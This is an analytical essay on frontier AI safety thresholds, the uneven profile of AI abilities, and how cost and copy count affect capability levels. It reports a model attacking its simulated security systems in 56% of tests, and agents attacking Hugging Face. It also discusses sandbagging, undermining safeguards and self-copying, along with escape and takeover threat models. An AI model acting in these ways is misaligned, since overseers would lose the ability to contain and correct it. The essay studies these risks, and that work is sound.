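Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one covers AI that helps more expert teams make new weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams, which it has tied to progress at twice the fastest earlier rate.

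All three companies therefore have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at different levels. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. OpenAI's is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Under Greenblatt's later formula, overall progress doubles if staff work 5.3 times faster. For a fivefold speedup, software research must run seven times as fast, since 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 = 5, and that requires staff to work about 34 times faster. If the progress in OpenAI's example, from its o1 model to o3, came entirely from software, 19 times faster would be enough. Both 19 and 34 are far above any estimate of present speedups. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold, as Anthropic may have done, and still be far from the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's.

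OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman research scientist as the earlier warning. But a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for deciding when a model has reached that level. Models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, and the definition doesn't distinguish those tasks from the whole job.

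### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI still rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported that Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

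In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack. It made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), citing three main pieces of evidence.

1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have met the answers in training, so this score counts for little by itself.
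2. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of them disclosed recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and found and used two zero-days along the way.
3. In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and linked them into working attacks. One attack broke out of the browser when it opened a file. Another took an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

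Full control of the machine is close to what the July discussion suggested was missing. But the threshold requires exploits of every severity in *many* critical systems, and the examples cover only one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. OpenAI may have more evidence than it described, or it may have decided not to wait for a longer list. Its framework allows this because it bases the decision on a judgment of all the evidence as well as on test scores.

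Because of the designation, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, delayed parts of its release, and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra tried it in none.

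OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It made the designation for Astra four days later, so it never had to stop work on a model it had officially called Critical under its promise to halt development. Starting on safeguards before the formal decision is sensible, and the framework provides for it. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached Critical, and therefore when its promise takes effect.

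Anthropic had acted on similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower weapons threshold.

### What the lists do well

Wildeford could challenge OpenAI within weeks of the attack because OpenAI had published its definition of Critical. Nobody could have made the same complaint about "Expert AGI", which has no list of tasks. A narrow threshold gives testers and critics something definite to work with, such as whether a model can break into a browser.

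The lists also avoid the need to average across skills and decide how much each should count. Whether Astra can write good poetry or run a shop has no bearing on whether it can find zero-days. Each threshold can have its own response. For example, Google DeepMind recommends weaker security for cyber uplift than for automated research, because it expects defenders to adapt and use AI themselves.

Tying thresholds to action has a drawback, though, because they attract attention from people with something to lose, and companies write the responses with competitors in mind. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, provided it says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers other public models when it decides whether a release adds risk. In such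 cases the capability level stays the same, but the company's response to it changes.

### Levels defined by their safeguards

Anthropic's policies have used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not defined any level above ASL-3 and that it intended to define the higher ones by the protections they would require, which he expected to be mainly about security. Confusion over what the levels would mean had already caused trouble in his conversations.

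If "ASL-4" means AI that needs ASL-4 protection, two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about its level, because one trusts ordinary defences more. Greenblatt could only guess how his own levels would correspond to ASLs. He put a 3x AI at late ASL-3 or early ASL-4, and thought it might reach ASL-4 for biology or hacking before it did for AI research. His 2024 complaint applies much less to Anthropic's 2026 thresholds for weapons and research, because those describe abilities.

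Google DeepMind's stealth level still partly has this problem, because it depends on what counts as "basic" oversight and on what the company can rule out. A company with poor tests would reach "cannot rule out" sooner than a company with good tests, even if both had the same model. That is reasonable for a safety rule, since uncertainty ought to count against the model. But it is a flaw in a shared description of ability, because two developers could report different levels for identical systems.

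### Lines that move

Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in just under two years. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise its own framework again before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, less than two weeks after it said it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

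Earlier revisions give critics reason to be suspicious. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version loosened this rule and that safety experts disagreed about the changes. That version also removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said it had not used in its work.

There is a good case for revising thresholds, because people who write them years ahead know little about the models they will apply to. When OpenAI designated Astra, it used the two conditions from April 2025 unchanged, so it did not change the threshold to keep that model below it. An early critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, but a model reached it within 17 months.

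The same critic thought the High threshold had the opposite fault. It requires *automating* attacks, and AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything.

The responses are less settled than the levels. OpenAI did not say in 2025 what safeguards would be good enough for Critical, so it had to work them out when it already had the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes changes that include safety cases and a review before a model moves to each new stage. OpenAI was also holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards.

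Outside checks are also limited. According to the post on OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, praises the new tracked levels but says that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment. In November, OpenAI brought in assessors from four organisations, including METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

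### Dangers that nobody listed

Thresholds written for one danger at a time protect only against the dangers a company lists, and companies disagree about which to list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society would have to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. The old Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it would be strange to stop tracking that ability.

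Google DeepMind still has a level for manipulation, though it calls the research behind that level nascent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, has risk tiers for manipulation and for loss of control, but neither is a tracked category in OpenAI's main framework.

OpenAI keeps a second list of AI abilities that it studies but doesn't yet set thresholds for. It includes acting alone over long periods, hiding abilities during tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying itself without help. OpenAI says its threat models for long autonomous action and self-copying were not mature enough for thresholds. Thresholds are therefore easiest to write for dangers people already understand.

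Dangers can also come from combinations of agents or abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together in large numbers, while the thresholds describe what a single model can do. OpenAI does note that strong hacking combined with long-range autonomy could let a model bypass the monitoring that all its other protections depend on. Carlsmith's approach handles combinations better, because his conditions describe abilities that are dangerous together, and a model may lack any one of them.

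The shared perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would not be tied to one danger. Pachocki wants developers to stay within them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that models began resolving open mathematical problems at a log perplexity of about 0.76, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A threshold for biology or hacking would not cover that danger, because it isn't specific to any subject.

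A perplexity score would not show which dangers a model poses either. Pachocki accepts that it doesn't map onto particular tasks, so a model at 0.7 might be better at designing viruses, breaking into banks or neither. The score is probably more useful for deciding when to test a model than what to test it for. OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations, and proposes requiring developers to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing before they pass the first limit.

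## Whether one score can describe an uneven set of abilities

A perplexity score and a level such as "Expert AGI" both reduce everything a model can do to one measure. Some researchers think a model's abilities rise together closely enough for that measure to be informative. Others think AI abilities are so uneven that an average misleads. A single number is useful to forecasters because they can plot it over many years, but a threat model depends on whether a system has the particular abilities its scenario requires.

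### The jagged frontier

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that AI abilities are uneven to Hans Moravec, who noticed in 1988 that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic to people.

Dell'Acqua, Mollick and co-authors gave this unevenness its current name, the "jagged technological frontier", in 2023. Some tasks fall inside the frontier and others outside it, even when they seem equally hard. In their experiment, Boston Consulting Group employees did consulting work with a chatbot's help. The chatbot made them faster, but on work beyond its abilities it raised their chance of error by 19 percentage points, according to *Cognition is All You Need* (2024).

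Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He contrasted AI with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history, thinks the 2023 paper probably inspired Karpathy. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes a test of several chatbots a few months after AI systems solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A software engineer told the chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

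### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who co-wrote the 2023 paper, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. For his test, he defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judged Fable to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He asked it for a short video, which he thought matched what a human expert could make using only code, and also gave it tasks in several fields.

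- **Hardware.** Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games, all on its first try.
- **Business.** He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take up 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties for the first issues, and put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.
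- **Scholarship.** Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game, and some of the readings ignored what Auden had said about the poems. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself.
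- **Research.** Fable wrote a paper on company registration fees, which estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was ahead of what he would expect from second-year PhD students. It was also 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. No human has fully checked the results.

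Mollick says the jaggedness is harder to describe now that it is no longer about simple errors. He mostly found failures of taste and judgment, which matter more for some threat models than for others. An AI that can't tell when its work has gone wrong would have trouble running a business on its own for months, as an escaped AI might have to do. The same AI could still be a formidable hacker, because a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. The keyboard test is a mild example of such hacking, since Fable had to figure out how an undocumented device worked from its software.

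One person ran these trials, most of them only once. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found them convincing but couldn't repeat them because he couldn't afford more than a few minutes of Fable.

The label "Jagged AGI" is also imprecise. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick using it in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Models released 19 months apart therefore share one label, although the later one can do far more. "Jagged" means that a system has gaps, but it doesn't specify where they are or how strong the system's best abilities are.

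### How to turn a profile into one number

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

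| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies tasks that anyone can mark by hand, so it doesn't depend on a fixed dataset that models could learn. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

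A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system with uneven abilities therefore does not meet this definition. Below 100%, though, strengths in some domains make up for weaknesses in others. An AI with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store new memories would score 90%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

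score = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in one domain and *p* sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more, until only the weakest one matters. Fourati prefers the mean of the results for every *p* from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
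| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the first table.) So the same profile can put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at zero. The geometric mean is especially sensitive to zeros. It is zero if any domain scores zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39. To support his combined score of 24%, he notes that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. That is weak support, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability.

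Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines published benchmark results using a method from educational testing, which assumes that each model has a single ability and each benchmark a certain difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, so the index can compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

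Giving each model a single index is very useful for tracking progress, but the method assumes one number per model is enough, which is the point in dispute. If a model is much better at hacking than its index suggests, the method treats the difference as an error in the fit.

### Profiles without a total

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI abilities separately and gives no overall score. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, where 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings are for November 2024.

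| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The ratings are two years old, and OECD staff published the scales in beta form, expecting to revise them. The table also combines ratings of different systems. Its creativity rating comes from AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, while typical language models got only a 2.

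Using more scales reduces averaging, but a single scale can still hide unevenness. Sony's robot dog AIBO and the model behind ChatGPT both scored 2 for social interaction. The model has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could handle questions in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but were nearer Level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve.

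Google DeepMind's framework of cognitive abilities also reports a profile. In their jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain how to compare such a profile with human performance. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They limit the result to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks.

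In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts at competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average at visual puzzles, which gives it an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above the experts and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91, so it was better at both and its abilities were more even. The index measures only unevenness, so an AI that was equally bad at everything would have an index of 0.

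The cap suits a summary for ordinary users, but it would hide differences that matter for some threat models. A model 3 standard deviations above the average hacker would look the same as one 10 above.

Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that lists drawn from human psychology could miss abilities that people don't have. Nor has anybody established that a model's results on cognitive tests carry over to real work. For some purposes they suggest profiles of practical skills instead.

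They now describe an AI's general level as a floor, with spikes where its abilities are stronger. They treat a rising floor as a warning sign because some tasks, such as planning a biological attack, take both reasoning and subject knowledge. An AI with very uneven abilities might still need people to fill its gaps. But they think an AI with spikes in the right places could transform society long before its floor reached AGI, so they would track both the floor and the spikes.

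### How closely abilities rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models' benchmark scores. It used 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had scores on all five of its main benchmarks. A single common factor explained 90% of the variation in those 19 models' scores, compared with 40% to 60% typically in human tests. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%.

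These results favour a single score. But the pattern weakened when Krakauer grouped the models by release date and used four benchmarks.

| Models released | Number of models | Variation explained by one factor | Average correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
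| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning, but he calls the result suggestive because the last group has only four models. The drop might also come partly from benchmarks that had become too easy, since small differences between near-perfect scores are mostly noise. The high figures have a flaw too. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so comparing models from several years will produce strong correlations even if the abilities have little to do with each other.

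When scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.90, knowing a model's score on one cuts the typical error in predicting its score on the other by 56%. At a correlation of 0.43, it cuts the error by only 10%.

The benchmarks may also be too alike. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that intelligence tests correlate because they all use problems with checkable answers, so psychologists keep measuring the same narrow part of intelligence. Krakauer's benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, but not taste, which was the subject of Mollick's complaints.

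The two sides can also both be right. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics, and 10, 25 and 40 on planning. Both scores rise by the same amount from each model to the next, so a single score ranks the models correctly. But every model is far better at mathematics than at planning, so a score of 90 would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the best model could manage a long project.

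### Two systems with the same average

Two invented systems show what this means for threat models. The scores are percentiles among skilled adults.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 75 | 99 |
| Running computer systems | 75 | 88 |
| Persuading people | 75 | 88 |
| Making money | 75 | 80 |
| Planning over months | 75 | 20 |
| **Average** | **75** | **75** |

The "Levels of AGI" ladder, which classifies systems by performance and generality, also puts them at the same level. Both reach the 50th percentile on at least four of the five abilities, and neither reaches the 90th on more than one. If "most tasks" requires no more than 80% of tasks, both are Competent AGI, Level 2.

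In the first threat model, an AI escapes and keeps itself running for a year. Suppose this requires at least the 60th percentile in all five abilities, because a failure in any of them ends the escape. System A meets this requirement. System B breaks out easily but then loses track of its plans and runs out of money or gets caught.

In the second, criminals use an AI to break into a well-defended hospital network. They choose the target, plan the operation and collect the ransom themselves, but they need hacking skill at the 99th percentile, which System B has and System A lacks.

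Changing the averaging rule doesn't solve the problem. The geometric mean is 75 for System A and about 66 for System B, which ranks the two correctly for the escape but wrongly for the hospital. Ranking by highest score is right for the hospital but wrong for the escape. A System C with B's hacking and planning scores swapped, so that it scores 20 for hacking and 99 for planning, would be no use for either plot. Yet B and C have the same average, geometric mean, highest score and lowest score, and the same jaggedness index if human scores have the same spread on each ability. Any formula that treats the five abilities alike will give B and C the same result.

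The current System B is enough for the hospital attack, even if a defender of single scores is right that real profiles are less extreme and that the lab will probably fix System B's planning in the next version. Its weakness in planning may also be little protection against an escape if it can hand the planning to another AI.

### Amdahl's law and full automation

Jaggedness also leads to an objection to milestones that require AI to do a whole job, such as the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a job gains when only part of it gets faster:

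overall speed = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

Here *f* is the fraction of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If AI does four-fifths of the work 20 times faster, the whole job goes only about 4.2 times faster. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is far better than people at 190 of them but no help with the other ten. If those ten take up 1% of the work, research can never go more than 100 times faster, however good AI gets at the other 190.

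Critics conclude that the last few activities to be automated could delay full automation for a long time. AI might write nearly all the code but still choose experiments poorly, and many fast AIs that choose badly might not help. Critics also point out that building better models takes work beyond that of a typical machine-learning researcher, such as collecting data and testing for safety.

Supporters answer that the definition already covers this. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it can do the job of the best human researchers, including whichever activity would otherwise hold it back. If it also works 30 times as fast as people, the ten slow activities take a thirtieth of the time, even where it is no better at them than people are, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. Getting near that ceiling would still require enough computing power for the experiments.

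The reply is sound as a point about the definition, and it shifts the disagreement to when AI will reach the milestone. Amdahl's law has little bearing on what happens after AI can do everything, but it is a good reason to expect a long gap between automating code and automating research. Supporters can argue that an AI good enough to do most of the job would learn the rest quickly. The critics doubt that. Narrow job knowledge, which led Greenblatt to loosen his definition of TEDAI, shows how a few hard-to-automate tasks can delay a milestone without mattering much.

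### What data would settle it

The most direct way to test a single score is to check whether it predicts an ability that wasn't used to calculate it. Evaluators could take 30 models released within the same few months, so that progress over time doesn't inflate the correlations between abilities. They would give every model the same difficult tests, including hacking, persuasion and long projects judged by human experts. They would then calculate each model's general score without the hacking results and check how well it predicts those results.

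The general score would be good enough for a particular danger if the typical error were small compared with the distance between two thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. It would not be good enough for hacking if several models with ordinary general scores turned out to be exceptional hackers. A score could be adequate for one danger and not another, and the people relying on it would need to repeat the test as training methods change.

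For the argument about full automation, an AI company would need to record how long its staff spend on each research activity and how much AI speeds up each one. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks would be a reasonable start. The company could then see whether the slowest activities are catching up or falling further behind.

Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever abilities it lacked. Their index for successive models, if it covered many tasks, could be used to test whether jaggedness lasts. They leave proper measurement of real models to later research, and the index's drop from 1.50 to 0.91 between two Gemini models is based on only two tasks.

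## Whether a level should fix cost, speed and number of copies

An entry in a profile of abilities, such as "hacks at the 99th percentile", leaves out how much money was spent on the test. An AI that gets longer to think, or more attempts, often solves problems it would otherwise fail. In an experiment in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent fixed a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, 47% of the time on a low thinking setting and 99% of the time on a high one. Clearer instructions worked about as well as more thinking.

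Saying that an AI "can do X" means very little without a limit on the resources it may use. A simple program that tries every possible proof will eventually prove any theorem that has a proof, though it might take many billions of years. So anyone who says that an AI "can" do something has some limit in mind, and the dispute is over whether to write that limit into the definition.

### Open problems at $300 each

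Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test built from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The AI must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work, whichever comes first.

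A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's failed attempts all ran out of money, not time.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varying the set-up.

| | Benchmark run | All attempts together |
|---|---|---|
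| Attempts per problem | 1 | mostly 2 to 5 |
| Total cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Problems solved | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per problem solved | about $10,000 | about $44,000 |

Epoch AI warns that only the benchmark run counts as a score, because the other attempts followed no fixed rules. But those other attempts still show how much Astra's ability to solve a problem depends on the budget. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets may have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in two of four attempts, and those two cost $405 and $1,384. So it can't solve the problem for $300, but it has perhaps an even chance with a few times as much.

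The score also depends on what OpenAI charges. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom first calculated Astra's costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so they recalculated every cost and stopped counting the disproof of Problem 1, which cost $405 at Astra's prices but less than $300 at Sol's. If Astra's prices had matched Sol's, the same proofs would have scored three problems instead of two.

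Part of the cost comes from having to write the answer as a formal proof. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Astra may therefore have found some arguments that it lacked the budget to write out.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That count doesn't show whether OpenAI had a better model, spent more money, or both. OpenAI's Noam Brown said of ten results the company had announced earlier, "we didn't spend a lot on each problem" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He thought the company could spend much more.

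Extra spending doesn't always help, though. Epoch AI's 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems all failed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that more reinforcement learning can let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at run time.

### Conditions on cost and speed

Existing definitions differ in how much of this they fix.

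| Definition | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's t-AGI | people have a time limit, the AI has none | deliberately left out |
| Karnofsky's condition about jobs | none set | about the cost of employing people |
| Google DeepMind's research automation level | none set | about the cost of the team it replaces |
| Greenblatt's 3x and 10x AIs | none set | an AI budget as large as the staff's salaries |
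| TEDAI | at least twice as fast as top experts | at most five times as much as the experts |

METR's time horizons also don't specify a cost, which can be high near a model's limit. According to figures from an article attributed to Ord and quoted on Hacker News, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the edge of its range, where it failed half the time. A commenter in the same thread replied that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

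Greenblatt first required a TEDAI to cost at most half as much as top experts. He dropped this condition because such an AI would change the prices. Suppose an expert costs $200 an hour and an AI does the same work for $50. Employers would rush to buy AI work, which would push up the price of computing power, while experts who lost their jobs would accept lower pay. If the AI's price rose to $100 and the expert's wage fell to $110, the AI would no longer meet the condition, although the AI itself had not changed.

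Greenblatt considered keeping the "twice as cheap" rule but using the wages and computing prices that earlier trends would have produced without the AI. He settled instead on the looser limit of five times the experts' cost. A reader objected that people would then still be cheaper for some tasks, by up to a factor of five, so human brainwork would not be "totally obsolete", which was what Greenblatt wanted the level to mark.

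Requiring an AI to cost at most five times as much as a person on every task is much more demanding than the number five suggests. An AI with uneven abilities that just met this condition on its worst task would be far better and cheaper than people on nearly everything else. By contrast, an AI that cost exactly half as much as people at every task would be less impressive than it sounds. Companies spend far less on computing than on salaries, so even if every dollar of computing did two dollars' worth of work, people would still earn most of the money paid for mental work.

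The five-times limit also can't be applied to tasks that no expert has managed. People had worked on Problem 1 for 95 years before Astra disproved the conjecture, so there is no human price to compare with $405. For ordinary tasks, the fair comparison is the cost per finished task. An AI that costs $15 an hour is cheaper by the hour than the developers in METR's first group, who were paid $150, but it isn't cheaper per finished task if it needs 30 attempts to succeed once.

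Tom Davidson counts tasks as "readily" automatable if organisations could profitably hand them to AI within a year, so his definition also depends on what is profitable for the employer. The reader who thought a year too long also doubted the profit condition. If AI work is scarce and very valuable, a company may earn more by using it elsewhere and letting people keep some of their old jobs, as long as those jobs don't hold anything else up. Under Davidson's definition, the tasks in those jobs would not be readily automatable, even if AI could do them perfectly well.

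### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

None of these definitions fixes the number of copies. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes the number in its definition of "powerful AI", which he repeats from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It can work alone for days or weeks, and although it has no body, it can direct laboratory equipment or robots. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

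This level suits an argument about takeover. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world and can take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks this group would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. A single AI that was just as capable but worked at human speed would have a much harder time.

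However, the bundle covers a wide range. Two million copies at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as 20 million people, while nine million copies at a hundred times human speed could do as much as 900 million. An AI could also meet the condition on quality years before it met the one on numbers. Two people who agree about how clever models will be might therefore disagree about when "powerful AI" will arrive, only because they expect different numbers of chips to be available to run the models.

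### How many copies a budget can run

The number of copies is a simple division:

number of copies = available inference compute ÷ compute that one copy uses

If doubling a copy's speed doubles the compute it uses, an owner with a fixed supply of chips has to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones.

Outsiders rarely know either quantity, but they can express both in dollars. Adamczewski and Bloom give the cost and working time of all 14 of Astra's successful attempts. The attempts cost $9 to $22 an hour, with a median of about $15. At the median rate, one agent running continuously for a year would cost about $131,000.

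| Spending in a year | Astra agents it could run all year |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 |
| $64.3 billion | about 490,000 |
| $263 billion | 2 million |
| $6.6 trillion | 50 million |

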